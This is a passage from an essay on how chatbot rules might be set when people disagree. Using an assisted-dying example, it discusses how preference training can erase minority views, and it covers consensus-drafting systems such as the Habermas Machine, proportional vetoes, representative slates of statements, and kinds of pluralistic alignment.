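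Parliament was able to reject part of a recommendation that the Warnock Committee had passed by 14 to 2. If nobody has that power over a chatbot's rules, a narrow majority's view takes effect directly, which could be a reason for the people who write the rules to seek wide support first. But they need to agree on something definite. When the President's Commission wrote that everyone should have an "adequate" level of health care, Congress could have decided what that meant. If a chatbot's instructions are to discuss a subject "with adequate care", the meaning depends on how the model behaves in each conversation, and neither side can know the result in advance.

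It could equally be a reason to record dissent, because the losing side gets no second hearing. Bogner and Menz argued that divided advice lets the public see that politicians make the decision, but that benefit doesn't apply when no politician decides. Nobody can tell from talking to a chatbot that a large minority objected to one of its rules. Companies also revise their rules much more often than parliaments legislate on embryos, so a published objection might be useful within months.

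A company can act on both answers, since one is about the text the model follows and the other is about what the public learns. They conflict mainly during bargaining, when members who know they can publish a dissent may give up on agreement too early.

### How 60–40 can become 98–2

Suppose 100 people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with adults who ask about it in a country where it is legal. Sixty hold view A, that the chatbot should explain assisted dying like any other lawful medical option. Forty hold view B, that it should first raise palliative care and other support, and describe assisted dying only if the user still wants to know.

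A company shows all 100 people an A-style answer and a B-style answer, and 60 prefer A. In the textbook version of training on human preferences, the odds that the model gives the A-style answer are its odds before training multiplied by (60/40)^(1/β). The company chooses β. A high value keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and a low value pushes it harder towards the answers that people preferred. If the model gave both answers equally often before training, the results are:

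| β | Odds of an A-style answer | A-style answers | B-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

Values around 0.1 are common, so a view that 40% of people hold could nearly disappear from the chatbot's answers without anyone deciding to remove it. Real training is more complicated, but *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) found early evidence that standard methods make a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in a population. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that training on pooled preferences may build in a "consensus value system". The word "consensus" fits poorly here, since the 100 people never discussed anything and 40 of them disagreed.

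### One agreed text

A company could instead ask people to agree on a text before it trains the model. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that helps small groups do this. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. They tested it on British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but a group could use the same procedure to write rules for a chatbot:

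1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
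6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 of the groups, one person acted as mediator. That person had some training and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced chair.

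Opinions also converged. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% before the discussions to 39% after. When 372 other people only read and rated each other's opinions, their groups did not converge. Asch's students had to disagree aloud in front of a unanimous majority, but these participants wrote in private and never met, so embarrassment is a less likely explanation for their agreement.

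### What happened to minority critiques

Tessler and colleagues measured how much influence minorities had on the wording of group statements. They used a language tool to place every opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, then estimated how much weight each side had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements, which suggests that the critiques increased their influence.

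People's own views moved more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Minorities thus gained influence over the text while losing some of their members. The shift may well have been honest persuasion, because participants reported their positions individually in a survey. But someone who reads only the final statement could not tell persuasion from acquiescence.

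The weight of 0.36 is also hard to interpret. A statement can fall in the middle of the line because it recommends something moderate, or because it reports that most members want one thing and some want another. The researchers acknowledge that people may have endorsed a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" rather than as their own view. So an endorsement could reflect an overlapping consensus, a compromise or only an accurate summary, as could a signature on a commission's report.

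A company could make the result easier to interpret by asking members for one more critique after the last vote and publishing these critiques beside the winning statement. They would serve as something like a formal dissent and require almost no extra work.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) objected in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that minorities did well only on average. The system's voting rule, the Schulze method, is majoritarian, so it doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group. They imagined 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if everyone regards the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers it to them.

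One proposal uses the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which lets a group reject statements in proportion to its size. A group with 40% of the members can reject a statement if all of them prefer more than 60% of the possible statements to it. A group with 60% of the members can reject it if all of them prefer more than 40% of the possible statements to it.

Suppose the possible statements about assisted dying are spread evenly along a line from pure A to pure B, and everybody prefers statements nearer their own end. Majority voting picks the statement closest to A. Under the proportional veto, the 40 people who hold B can reject the 40% of statements nearest A, and the 60 who hold A can reject the 60% nearest B. This leaves only the statement 40% of the way from A to B.

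However, this depends on which statements the model drafts. If half of them fell in the first tenth of the line, the surviving statement would be in that tenth too, and the 40 people would get almost nothing. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. Whoever sets up the model has the kind of influence that a commission's staff have over its drafts.

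The evidence for the proportional veto is also weaker than that for the Habermas Machine. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. In these simulations, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable minority would have vetoed. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but they did much worse when they had not been tuned to the population. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a different remedy that applies a fairness rule to each word or part of a word as the model writes the statement.

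The Habermas Machine experiments had at most five discussants per group, so it remains unclear whether a single text can work for large groups. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the method might produce short, bland statements if it sought the endorsement of thousands. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. This could exclude the view of a minority spread across the tables. If 20% of the people hold a view, a table has two of them on average, and if the tables' statements omit that view, it won't be carried into the next stage.

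### Several texts

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, gave up looking for one statement that suits everybody. Their method produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, and gives any group that is large enough and sufficiently united a claim to one of them. It works like this for *n* people and *k* statements:

1. A language model writes the statement that would best satisfy some *n*/*k* of the people, judged by the least satisfied person among them.
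2. The statement goes on the slate, and the *n*/*k* people who like it most drop out.
3. The process repeats with everyone else until there are *k* statements.

The researchers proved a guarantee about the slate, assuming the model writes the best possible statements and predicts people's opinions perfectly. Each person is matched with one statement, and every statement gets an equal share of the people. The guarantee is that no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their own matches below it.

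In the assisted dying example, *n* is 100, so a group needs 100/*k* members to claim a statement:

| Statements on the slate (*k*) | People needed to claim one | Claims for A (60 people) | Claims for B (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 2 |

With a slate of two statements, the guarantee does not cover the 40 people who hold B, so two differently worded versions of A would satisfy it. The procedure would probably produce a better result for them, because after setting aside 50 people who hold A, it would search for a statement acceptable to the remaining ten who hold A and the 40 who hold B.

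A slate of three statements must include at least one for B. But readers can't infer the group sizes from it, because two statements for B and one for A would also satisfy the guarantee. Only a slate of five has to match the group sizes exactly, with three statements for A and two for B.

Whoever chooses the slate size, *k*, decides which minorities have a claim: a view held by 10% of people needs a slate of at least ten to have one. A company could easily pick a small number for brevity without noticing whom it had excluded. It would be better to publish slates of several sizes, or at least to choose the size before seeing anyone's opinions.

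### Does the slate represent people?

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion. They asked 100 Americans for their opinions and condensed these into five statements, three clearly pro-choice, one clearly pro-life and one in between. They then asked another 100 Americans to rate the statements, and matched 20 of them to each one. In this second group, 84 people said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

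The researchers also gave the opinions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and simply asked it for five statements. The corresponding figure was 78, so much of the success may have come from allowing five statements rather than from the procedure. The procedure did leave some groups with a complaint, but they were smaller than the 20 members needed to break the guarantee. Under the guarantee's test, with statements from the other slate as the alternatives, the largest such group had five members, compared with nine for the simple request.

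OpenAI partly funded this work through a programme on public participation. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that its teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated.

A slate can also mislead readers about how common each view is. In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to the earlier paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) gave the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would suggest an even split. Their version limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion to support, so the nine would get nine-tenths of the text.

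They tested this on patients' drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality, but GPT-4o estimated the satisfaction scores, and nobody asked the patients or residents. Like the proportional veto, the newer theory handles harder problems than the abortion study did but has less evidence from real people. The method is also slow. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that writing the statements takes many calls to a language model, which makes the method unsuitable while a chatbot is answering somebody.

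For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggested a sensible safeguard that would give participants the final say on whether the model had represented them. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as the generated ones, and the organisers would reject the slate if the votes on any participant's statement revealed a large group that the slate had left out.

### Three kinds of pluralism

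A minister can read a slate and make a decision, but a company has to turn the slate into a chatbot's behaviour. Parliament could not both permit and forbid the same research on an embryo, whereas a chatbot can explain two views in one answer or give different answers to different users.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

| Kind | What the model does | In the assisted dying example |
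|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers to a question | Explains the legal option and the case for considering palliative care first, and mentions that people disagree about the order |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a perspective that somebody has chosen | Follows B for a hospice that selects it and A for a clinic that prefers A |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a particular population would | Gives an A-style answer in 60% of conversations and a B-style answer in 40% |

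The first kind is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The distributional kind is useful for predicting survey answers but much less useful for advice, because two people with the same illness could get different answers by chance.

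Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment. Twenty-nine had a clear aim and tested it against the opinions of a defined group. Among these, Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism. The counts add up to more than 29 because some works pursued more than one aim or studied more than one kind of group. Overton pluralism, the approach closest to a range-of-views report, therefore has the least evidence behind it, and none of its four cases checked whether a model covered the views of a particular country or subgroup.

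The survey also explains how an accurate average can hide large errors. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group support a proposal. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still correctly predicts 50% support overall.

Some progress has come from simpler designs. An earlier system produced several perspectives by combining a main model with models trained on particular communities and a further model that merged their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to produce several perspectives directly.

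### Firm prohibitions

Some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. If 60% of people think a chatbot should refuse to help with a biological weapon and 40% disagree, distributional pluralism would have it refuse 60% of the time. Someone who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). Steerable pluralism would be no better, because the most dangerous users would choose the most permissive setting. A prohibition therefore needs a single text, preferably one with very wide support, and a model that applies it consistently.

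While a commission waits for wide support, the chatbot may go on doing what some members want to forbid. Aiming for consensus then favours whoever benefits from having no rule, as critics of the EU's expert group thought when the phrase "red lines" disappeared from its guidelines. A commission could avoid this by deciding in advance which behaviour is forbidden until a large majority permits it. That seems the better starting point for severe and irreversible harm. It would give every cautious minority a veto over ordinary controversial subjects, so members should first have to make a case that the harm is severe.

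Members who reject a prohibition, or think it too weak, should be able to publish a formal dissent. Users might borrow the arguments to talk a company's model out of its rule, but determined users can invent such arguments themselves, and the company need not put the dissents in the model's instructions. Like the predictions of Warnock's dissenters, they would be most useful to people who later reconsider the prohibition.

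### Default behaviour

For matters such as tone, length and how much medical detail to give, a company can choose a default and let people change it. A text that nobody strongly dislikes is a good basis for the default, so the proportional veto fits better than a majority vote. Steerable pluralism can serve the people who want something else. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts adapting to an individual user as part of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat such adaptation separately, because predicting what one person likes doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement among many people.

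Assisted dying shows the limits of this approach. The 40 people who hold B are probably worried about a lonely, depressed stranger who asks the chatbot about assisted dying and gets an A-style answer, not about their own conversations. Letting them choose B for themselves does not protect that stranger, who may never look at the settings.

A company should therefore ask who would suffer if a setting was a mistake. If only the person who chose it would be harmed, a free choice is fine. If someone vulnerable could be harmed, the rule needs a minimum that no setting can remove. Here, the chatbot might always mention sources of support to anyone who seems to be in distress, whichever style the user or clinic has selected. Some of the 40 would accept this as a compromise, and the others should be able to put on record that they think it is not enough.

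Settings can also fail to work as labelled. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a broadly defined group can reduce the members' views to a stereotype. A hospice that asks for "a Catholic perspective" might get one that many of its Catholic patients do not share. A few correct answers would not prove that the setting works, either. In one of the areas studied in *Whose Alignment?*, models were similarly accurate in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how faithfully they followed an organisation's way of deciding.

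### Answers on contested moral questions

When a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong, a chatbot can give something like a short range-of-views report. This suits the question because the user can think about the arguments without needing everyone else to agree with her conclusion. She can also ask for the best case for one side instead.

But a list of views can make an unacceptable one look respectable. If 15% of people thought disabled patients had a duty to choose assisted dying to save public money, their view would get a place on a slate of seven statements, because a group needs only 15 people in 100 to claim one. Raising the threshold would not solve this, because a view's popularity is a poor test of whether it is decent. A higher threshold would remove careful positions that only 3% of people hold and keep any cruel view that became common enough.

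Somebody therefore has to decide which views a chatbot may present as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues allow for such restrictions. Dryzek and Niemeyer called this kind of agreement on legitimate positions meta-consensus. A company could set the limits in a single text, as it would for a prohibition, and publish the views it excluded, its reasons and any dissents. The limits should apply only to what the chatbot presents as reasonable. If a user asks whether anyone believes that disabled people have a duty to die, the chatbot can still truthfully answer that some people do and explain what is wrong with the idea.

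Listing views can also create a false balance about facts, as it can in a commission's report. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that models were bad at this in 2024. An answer about assisted dying should present the evidence on how well palliative care controls pain before the moral positions that depend on it.

The company must also decide how much space each view gets. The word-limit method would give A 60 words and B 40 in a 100-word answer. This split is appropriate if the user asked what people think. If she asked what she should think, each view should get as much space as its arguments need, because the number of people who accept an argument does not make it better or worse.
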